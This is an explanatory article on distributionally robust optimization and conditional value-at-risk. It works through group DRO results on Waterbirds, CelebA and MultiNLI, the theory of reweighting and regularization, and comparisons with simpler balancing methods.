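# Distributionally robust optimization and CVaR objectives: training on the worst groups and the worst losses

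## Average loss, worst-group loss and tail loss

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) are closely related ways of choosing a model, or a plan of action, by how it performs in bad cases instead of on average. DRO minimizes the highest expected loss over a chosen set of data distributions. CVaR is the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. CVaR comes from finance, and researchers now apply both ideas to image classifiers, robots and language models.

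### What the average hides

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on one example. Take a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Its loss on a photograph is close to zero when it gives the right label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to bring the losses down. But a change in θ that lowers the loss on one photograph may raise it on another, so training needs a rule that condenses many losses into a single number. The usual rule is the average, and empirical risk minimization (ERM) is training by that rule. With N training examples, each an input x with its label y, ERM looks for the θ that minimizes

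(1/N) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; x_N, y_N)],

where ℓ is the loss.

An average weights each group of examples by its size. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a model that gets every member of it wrong and everything else right has an accuracy of 99%. Real classifiers can have a similar gap. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network by ERM to recognize blond and dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair color and gender. The smallest group, blond men, held 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. Average accuracy on new photographs was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, was 41.1%. On Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds,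 the two figures were 97.3% and 60.0%.

In Waterbirds, the background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so relying on the background instead of the bird raises a model's average training loss very little. But the networks had fitted nearly every training image in every group, and the large gap appeared only on new images, so the small weight of some groups in the training average cannot fully explain the gap.

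A model's failures may not match any predefined group. ERM allows occasional large losses on difficult examples if this lowers the average (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*), and those examples may have nothing obvious in common. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on seven of ten training examples and losses of 0.5, 2 and 6 on the other three. Its mean loss is 9.2/10 = 0.92. A second model with a loss of 1 on all ten examples has a mean of 1, so ERM selects the first model, although its worst loss is six times as large. Whether that is the right choice depends on what a loss of 6 represents, which the mean doesn't show.

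### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO replaces the average with a worst case. Its general form is a minimum over models of a maximum over distributions:

minimize over θ the maximum, over all Q in 𝒬, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here E_Q is the expected value when examples come from the distribution Q, and 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, the set of distributions DRO considers. For a fixed model, the inner maximum is the model's highest expected loss under any distribution in 𝒬. The outer minimum is over models, so DRO chooses the model for which this highest loss is lowest.

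The DRO objective depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, there is nothing to maximize over and DRO is the same as ERM. In group DRO, the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, 𝒬 contains every mixture of some predefined groups. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, which is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the objective reduces to the worst group's average loss.

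The worst-group loss is still an average, taken over a single group. Suppose the ten examples are split into two groups of five. The first contains the loss of 6 and four of the losses of 0.1, so its mean is 1.28. The second contains the losses of 0.5 and 2 and the remaining three losses of 0.1, so its mean is 0.56. The worst-group loss is then 1.28, not far above the overall mean, because the four easy examples bring down the first group's average. Group DRO protects the groups its designer has defined, but an example can keep a high loss if the rest of its group has low losses.

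The uncertainty set can instead be much wider, such as a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a given statistical distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a set this general can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to distributions that will never occur. The extreme version guards against the single worst outcome, however improbable. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, explains that if engineers require a structure to withstand every conceivable storm, flood or earthquake, there may be no design that qualifies. An objective between the average and the absolute worst is needed, and CVaR provides a range of them.

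### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The tail level α is the fraction of outcomes included in the tail, starting from the worst, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Many finance papers label the same tail by its complement, 0.95. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the threshold that separates the worst α fraction of outcomes from the rest, or more exactly, the smallest number exceeded by at most a fraction α of the losses. CVaR at level α is the average loss over that worst fraction.

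For the ten losses and α = 0.2, the tail consists of the two worst examples, and CVaR is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. VaR is 0.5, since exactly two of the ten losses lie above it. The rival model, which has a loss of 1 on every example, has a CVaR of 1, so minimizing CVaR selects the rival model, whereas ERM selects the original one.

Computed this way, CVaR looks awkward to minimize, because any change in the model may change which examples belong to the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the difficulty with a formula that needs no sorting and no prior knowledge of VaR. For a random loss L,

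CVaR at level α = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α },

where (L − η)₊ equals L − η if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Raising η by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount and decreases the second by the same amount times the fraction of losses above η, divided by α. The two changes cancel when exactly a fraction α of the losses lies above η, that is, when η is at the edge of the tail. The second term is then the average amount by which the tail losses exceed η, so adding η gives the average tail loss.

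For the ten losses with η = 2, only the loss of 6 exceeds η, by 4, so the expectation is 4/10 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2, and the total is 2 + 2 = 4, as before. Setting η to 0.1 gives 4.2, and setting it to 3 gives 4.5. Any η from 0.5 to 2 gives 4, because every value in that range separates the two worst losses from the other eight. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the values of η that minimize the total always form such an interval, sometimes a single point, and that VaR is its left end.

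They also proved that one can minimize over the decision and η together. In machine learning, this means training η as one more parameter alongside θ. If the loss is convex in θ (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is also a global one), the joint problem is convex too. Neural networks do not meet that condition, so the formula still defines the objective but does not guarantee that training will find its minimum.

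### CVaR as a form of DRO

CVaR has a second formula, which Curi and colleagues take as the basis of their training method:

CVaR at level α = max over Q of E_Q[L], where Q gives no example more than 1/α times its original weight.

This is the inner maximum of DRO, with an uncertainty set that contains every reweighting of the data within the cap. In the ten-loss example, each loss starts with a weight of 1/10. At α = 0.2, a weight can grow by a factor of at most 5, to 1/2. The worst permitted reweighting puts 1/2 on the loss of 6, 1/2 on the loss of 2 and nothing on the rest, which gives a weighted average of 3 + 1 = 4.

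A short argument shows that the two formulas must agree. Take any permitted Q and any η. Since L is never more than η + (L − η)₊, and since Q raises no weight by more than a factor of 1/α,

E_Q[L] ≤ η + E_Q[(L − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(L − η)₊] / α.

So the average loss under any permitted reweighting is at most the value of the first formula at any η. Both equal the tail average when the reweighting spreads all its weight evenly over the worst α fraction and η is the loss at the edge of that tail. The maximum over reweightings and the minimum over η therefore both equal CVaR.

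With this formula in hand, α acts as a dial between the average and the maximum, as the ten losses show.

| Tail level α | Largest weight on one example | CVaR of the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 0.92 (the mean) |
| 0.5 | 1/5 | 1.74 |
| 0.2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 (the maximum) |

By the same formula, CVaR is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a fraction α or more of the data, including groups that nobody has labeled. Putting all the weight on a group with a fraction p of the data multiplies its members' weights by 1/p, which the cap of 1/α permits whenever p is at least α. CVaR is usually higher than these group averages, since the worst α fraction may be a mixture of unrelated hard cases. However, Q can't give weight to events that have none in the training data.

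Curi and colleagues describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail for finite datasets. For the ten losses, it would mean averaging 0.5, 2 and 6, which gives 2.83 instead of 4, because the definition includes the example exactly at the threshold. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) showed in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the minimum formula always equals the average over the worst α fraction (also called "expected shortfall"), provided that losses at the threshold are counted only as much as needed to fill that fraction. At α = 0.15, the tail of the ten losses holds one and a half examples, so CVaR is (6 + ½ · 2)/1.5, or about 4.67.

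### Why CVaR and not VaR

VaR was established long before CVaR. Heath's talk *Coherent Measures of Risk* called it the principal tool for measuring risk in finance at the time, and financial regulations refer to it. Its most obvious defect is that it ignores how large the losses beyond the threshold are. If the worst of the ten losses changes from 6 to 600, VaR at α = 0.2 stays at 0.5, while CVaR rises from 4 to 301. Rockafellar makes the same objection to safety rules that only cap the probability of a violation, because under such rules an inconvenience counts the same as a disaster. This objection alone is nearly decisive for anyone worried about catastrophic failures.

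VaR's other defect is that it violates subadditivity, the requirement that the risk of two positions held together not exceed the sum of their separate risks. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists this among four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and calls measures with all four coherent. The other three are that a position whose losses are never smaller than another's must not count as less risky, that adding a fixed loss must raise the risk by the same amount, and that doubling every loss must double the risk.

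Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two bonds that never default together. If each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and α = 0.05, each bond's VaR is 0, because a default is rarer than 5%. A portfolio of both has an 8% chance of losing 100, so its VaR is 100. VaR therefore rates each bond as riskless but the pair as risky, which would give a manager who relied on it a reason not to diversify. The CVaR of each bond is 80, since four fifths of its worst 5% of outcomes are defaults, and the CVaR of the pair is 100, well below the sum of the two bonds' CVaRs, 160.

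Coherence also matters for training, because every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some convex set of distributions. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) restates this standard theorem for engineers. Every coherent risk measure is therefore a DRO objective for some uncertainty set, while VaR is not one because it is not coherent. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR remains coherent, and their minimum formula still holds, for the discrete losses that finite samples produce.

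The choice of measure does not always matter. In their first paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that when losses follow a normal distribution and the required average return is a binding constraint, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest VaR and the lowest variance. CVaR is most useful when the tail is heavier or more lopsided than a normal distribution's, because the spread of ordinary outcomes is then a poor guide to the worst ones.

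### A tail of examples and a tail of outcomes

So far the tail has been a set of training examples, the photographs with the highest losses. In robotics and reinforcement learning, the tail is usually the worst α fraction of an agent's random outcomes. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects in one run. Even with a fixed policy and starting point, the return varies by chance, because a sensor may misread a distance or the ground may give way. Since a high return is good, whereas a high loss is bad, the CVaR of the return is the average over the lowest α fraction of returns, and the agent tries to maximize it. If ten equally likely runs had returns equal to the ten losses with their signs reversed, the average return would be −0.92 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 would be −4.

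Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. A robot that plans for the absolute worst case may find no acceptable path through the rubble, while one that plans for the average may take a route that jeopardizes the mission. Rockafellar observes that averages suit long-running operations, where good and bad luck can even out. A robot stuck under debris has no later runs to make up for the failure. A planner that uses CVaR can treat the negative of the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle as a cost and keep the average of the worst α fraction of costs low.

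The arithmetic is the same in both settings, but the optimization problems differ. A classifier trains on a fixed set of examples, so changing the model changes only their losses and therefore which ones are in the tail. A policy partly determines what happens to the agent, so changing it can remove some dangers and create others. A bad run also does not identify a hard example for the agent to study, since the same policy in the same place may succeed the next time. Because an agent acts in many steps, its designer must also decide whether to apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole run, or at every step, to the return from that point on.

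## How group DRO trains on the worst group, and why it needs regularization

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, in addition to the input x and the label y. The trained model takes only x as input, so it can make predictions on new examples without group labels.

### The algorithm

The most direct way to lower the worst group's loss is to find that group at each step and train on it. An earlier algorithm worked this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and shifts the weights gradually. With m groups, and with L_g(θ) as the average loss over the training examples in group g, the objective is to

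minimize over θ the maximum, over all weights q, of q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This is the maximum over mixtures of groups that defines group DRO, and in this form the algorithm can alternate between small changes to the weights and small changes to the model. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
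2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a fixed step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Subtract η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y) from θ. This is an ordinary gradient step, which moves θ in the direction that lowers the example's loss fastest, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose groups A and B each have a weight of 0.5, and η_q is 0.5, a large value that makes the change easy to see. The algorithm draws an example from A with a loss of 2. A's weight becomes 0.5 · e¹ = 1.359, while B's stays at 0.5. Dividing both by their sum, 1.859, gives 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B, and the gradient step is scaled by 0.731. If the next example comes from B and has a loss of 0.2, B's weight grows by a factor of only e^0.1 = 1.105, and the weights after renormalization are 0.711 for A and 0.289 for B.

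If the losses stayed at 2 and 0.2, A would have about 99% of the weight after five draws from each group. But A's loss normally falls, because its growing weight lengthens the gradient steps on its examples. A's weight stops growing relative to B's once their losses are equal. Sagawa and colleagues found that the running time of group DRO differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

They also proved that the algorithm converges when the losses are convex and bounded and have bounded gradients. If one averages the parameters over T steps, the expected gap between the resulting worst-group loss and the lowest possible one is at most

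2m · √(10K/T),

where K depends on the sizes of the losses, gradients and parameters, and grows with log m. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for T shows that the algorithm needs on the order of m² log m / ε² examples to come within ε of the optimum. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduced this to m log m / ε², which is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. They trace the extra factor of m to the high variance of the gradients in the original algorithm, and one of their remedies is to draw an example from every group at each step. The saving matters more with hundreds of groups than with four. Neither guarantee extends to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

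### Three datasets with known shortcuts

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each dataset had a known attribute that was spuriously correlated with the label, and they made one group for every combination of attribute and label.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
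| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond, dark hair | male or female | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral, contradictory | negation word or none | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailed, with negation) |

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, so there are enough examples of the combinations that are rare in training to measure accuracy on them.

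In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers helped produce the sentences, and as a result the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are disproportionately common in contradictions. A model that relies on these words will probably get some entailments wrong. For example, "The museum opens every day of the year" entails "The museum never closes for a holiday", but the model might predict a contradiction because of the word "never".

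### When every group's loss is near zero

An overparameterized network, which has enough parameters to fit its whole training set, can bring its average training loss close to zero. Every group's loss must then be close to zero too. Since losses are never negative, a group that makes up a fraction p of the data can have an average loss of at most 1/p times the overall average. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so when the overall average falls to 0.0001, their average loss is at most 0.012. The model is then nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The exponential factors approach 1 and the gradients approach zero, so the group weights and the model stop changing.

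To test this in practice, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. They used standard settings and trained until convergence. With both ERM and group DRO, accuracy on the worst group's training examples was at least 99% on all three datasets. But on new examples from CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was no higher than ERM's 41.1%. On MultiNLI, it was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ERM.

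Waterbirds was an exception, where worst-group test accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. The paper describes the overall result as no improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of almost 17 points. Many different networks fit the training images perfectly, and the changing group weights presumably led training to a better one. Even so, the network misclassified nearly a quarter of the worst group's test images after fitting all of that group's training images.

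The problem is therefore generalization. A network can memorize 56 photographs of waterbirds on land and still use the background to classify every other image. Its training loss on that group is then zero, but it has learned little that would help it classify a new waterbird on land.

### Strong penalties and early stopping

Regularization restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. A common form, the ℓ2 penalty, favors small parameters by adding λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the objective. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ for ResNet50 from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In a separate experiment, they kept the usual penalty but stopped training early. They trained ResNet50 for one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for 3 passes instead of 20.

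Worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent, was as follows:

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, regularization helps group DRO and harms ERM. A strongly regularized network can't fit every training example, and the objective determines which groups its errors fall in. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, because a group that small hardly affects the average loss. The group DRO network got 97.5% of its worst group right. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy within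 each group, so most of that advantage carried over to new images.

With early stopping, group DRO had slightly lower average test accuracy than ERM, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Only early stopping improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also tried seven ℓ2 penalties for BERT, with λ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or got worse. ℓ2 penalties can still help with language models. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies a related reweighting method to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a stronger penalty narrowed the range of the groups' validation losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

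### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize less well than large ones. In the regularized Waterbirds network, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. If two groups have the same training loss, the smaller one will probably have the higher test loss, so equalizing training losses does not equalize test losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its loss and minimized

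max over g of { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g },

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant that they chose by accuracy on the validation set. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink at that rate as a sample grows.

The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2. The added term is then 2/√56 = 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land, and would be 0.034 for a group of 3,500 images. The small group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 below the large group's. The term matters in group DRO because it can change which group is the worst. It would have no effect on ERM, since adding a constant to an average does not change which θ minimizes it.

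On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups' generalization gaps differed less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting C too high can favor the rarer groups too much. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, performance on landbirds on land began to drop. The adjustment also cannot replace regularization. The lowest possible value of the adjusted objective is C/√n, where n is the size of the smallest group, and a network with zero loss on every training example already reaches it.

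### Group DRO, ERM and upweighting

A simpler way to help small groups is upweighting, which gives every group the same total weight throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by drawing examples from each group equally often. They compared ERM, upweighting and group DRO, choosing the penalty strength and stopping time for each by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. For group DRO they also tuned C, but only at one penalty strength per dataset, to limit the advantage of an extra setting. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with the worst group first and the average second.

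| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. These drops are small next to the gains, but on Waterbirds the average error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse an error in the rare group is than an error elsewhere.

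Group DRO's advantage over upweighting is less clear. On the image datasets, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM. The paper reports standard deviations that reflect the limited number of test examples. If we treat the two scores as independent, group DRO leads upweighting by about two standard deviations on Waterbirds, one and a half on CelebA and six on MultiNLI, so the difference is clear only on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group there, at the expense of the others. Upweighting uses fixed weights, so it keeps boosting a small group even if that group turns out to be easy, while group DRO adjusts its weights according to the losses.

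The comparison also depends on the validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation examples, and that these labels are often unavailable. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced validation set made tuning on Waterbirds easier. They would expect tuning to be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set.

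Group DRO can work with imperfect groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and formed 64 groups from hair color, "wearing lipstick", and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO trained on these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty. But lipstick is closely related to gender, so the experiment does not test what happens when the designer misses the shortcut altogether.

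### When fixed weights can replace the worst case

Upweighting might do as well as group DRO if it used better fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights exist when the losses are convex, given some mild conditions on the set of models. Suppose group A has the loss θ² and group B the loss 4(1 − θ)². The maximum of the two is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both losses are 4/9, or about 0.44. Minimizing a weighted average with weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B gives the same θ. Equal weights give θ = 0.8, where A's loss is 0.64. But finding the right weights takes as much work as solving the worst-case problem.

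If the losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. A simplified version of the paper's counterexample has only three candidate models, whose losses on the two groups are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). DRO chooses the middle model, whose worst-group loss is 0.6. With group weights w and 1 − w, the models' weighted losses are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never more than 0.5, so one of the outer models always has the lowest weighted loss, although its worst-group loss is 1. Neural network losses are not convex, so reweighting is not generally guaranteed to match DRO. The group DRO algorithm is not guaranteed to find the middle model either, because its convergence proof also assumes convexity.

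### Why reweighting can end where ERM ends

The argument about near-zero losses shows that a single network can satisfy both objectives, but training under each objective can still lead to different networks, as it evidently did on Waterbirds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, identified conditions under which training leads to the same network. They define generalized reweighting as any method that gives each training example a weight, which can change from step to step, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. ERM, upweighting, group DRO and most other forms of DRO fit this definition.

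Their simplest result concerns linear models with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. A linear model predicts θ·x, and a gradient step changes θ by

−η · [q₁(θ·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + q_n(θ·x_n − y_n)x_n].

For any weights, this change is a linear combination of the input vectors x₁, …, x_n, so training can only reach points that differ from the starting point by such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those points fits all n labels. Any reweighting method whose training loss goes to zero must converge to that point, which depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights.

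For example, take two inputs, (1, 0, 1) with the label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with the label 0, and start from θ = (0, 0, 0). Infinitely many values of θ fit both examples, such as (1, 0, 0). Only (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) is also a linear combination of the two inputs, so gradient descent converges to it. Giving the second example a hundred times the weight of the first changes the path and speed of gradient descent, but it still converges to the same θ. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

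The training loss is guaranteed to go to zero if the step size is small enough, each example's weight settles to a constant, and none of these constants is zero. Group DRO's weights settled in the six-image experiment, as expected, since the exponential factor in its update goes to 1 as the losses go to zero. CVaR may not meet the last condition, because it gives zero weight to every example outside the tail. But if its training loss goes to zero, it converges to the same point as the other methods.

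Zhai and colleagues extended the result to fully connected neural networks. As the layers get wider, a network behaves more like a linear model throughout training, and the difference between its predictions when trained with reweighting and when trained with ERM shrinks to zero. The proof requires squared loss, a small step size and a particular initialization.

Classification usually uses the logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the parameters keep growing. For linear classifiers, their direction still converges. Zhai and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions on the weights, it converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. That definition doesn't depend on the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) had earlier asked whether fixed weights affect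 this limit, and *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the analysis to a class of nonlinear networks. In these networks, positive weights still leave the max-margin problem unchanged, but they can affect the path of training and, if several classifiers have the same largest margin, which one training converges to.

The effect of importance weighting depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier findings of no effect in neural networks all concerned losses that fall exponentially as predictions become more confident, such as the logistic loss. Zhai and colleagues cite a loss that falls more slowly, at a polynomial rate. For that loss, the linear classifier that training converges to does depend on the weights. They also suggest collecting more training data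 and starting from a better pretrained model, since the data and the starting point determine where training ends.

### Why regularization changes the outcome

The same theory helps explain why the ℓ2 penalties had to be so large. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if a penalized model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most on the order of √ε. A penalty too weak to raise the training loss noticeably therefore leaves the predictions almost unchanged. In their six-image experiment, all three methods converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10. Training accuracy can stay high even when the penalty keeps the training loss from vanishing, as it did for the strongly penalized group DRO network, which classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly.

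It is unclear how far these theorems apply to the networks in the experiments. The theorems describe training that continues indefinitely, and very wide networks that behave like linear models may behave differently from a ResNet50 that starts from pretrained parameters. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds under standard training shows that reweighting can make a difference even after a real network has fitted its training set. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), nevertheless concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

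The theory applies to the limit of training, so it doesn't cover early stopping. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied what reweighting does before that limit. They trained a small network on four types of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70.

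They explain the delay with a simplified model in which the network can freely choose its internal representation of each example. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, ERM takes about √R times as long to separate the rare classes from each other as to separate the common ones, or about 3.2 times as long for R = 10. Weighting classes inversely to the square root of their size removes this difference exactly, and the model still ends at the same point as under ERM. If training stops early enough, the reweighted model has learned the rare classes and the ERM model has not.

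This fits the results for early stopping, although Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied rare classes with fixed weights, not spurious correlations with group DRO's changing weights. Zhai and colleagues accept that reweighting with early stopping can beat ERM on what they call easy tasks, citing experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. But they also cite two larger benchmark studies of real applications, in which such methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

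## Group DRO against simpler remedies, with and without group labels

Group DRO uses group labels on the training data, and its users normally also choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Other methods can use the same labels and tuning without a worst-case objective. Upweighting did so on Waterbirds and CelebA and came close to group DRO. If simpler methods do as well as group DRO, most of its gain over ERM comes from the labels and the tuning.

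### Balancing the groups

Subsampling keeps every example of the smallest group, discards examples at random from the others until all groups are the same size, and trains by ERM on what remains. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 per group. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often, as in the upweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tested. Either method can balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels.

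In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods with group DRO. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which a model has to recognize toxic online comments, and mentions of a demographic group are spuriously correlated with toxicity. It is part of *WILDS*, a collection that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled to study realistic distribution shifts. For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy. Mean worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

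| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference is group DRO's lead on MultiNLI.

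The ERM results are also surprisingly high. Idrissi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size as well as the penalty and stopping time, and their ERM results beat Sagawa and colleagues' by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. In the table above, group DRO leads ERM by only 1.6 and 7.2 points on these datasets. ERM can therefore achieve much of the gain that earlier work credited to group DRO, if it is tuned with group labels.

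On MultiNLI, where tuning did not close the gap, Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too crude a fix. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model can't rely on them for most of its predictions and has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the correlation completely but keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights without discarding any data.

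Subsampling has practical advantages, though. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Subsampling's smaller drop in accuracy is consistent with the max-margin theory, which assumes positive weights, because discarding an example gives it a weight of zero and can move the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that cutting all groups to the same size can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

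### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned good features of the birds but given them too little weight in that layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% on ordinary images to 94% on grey.

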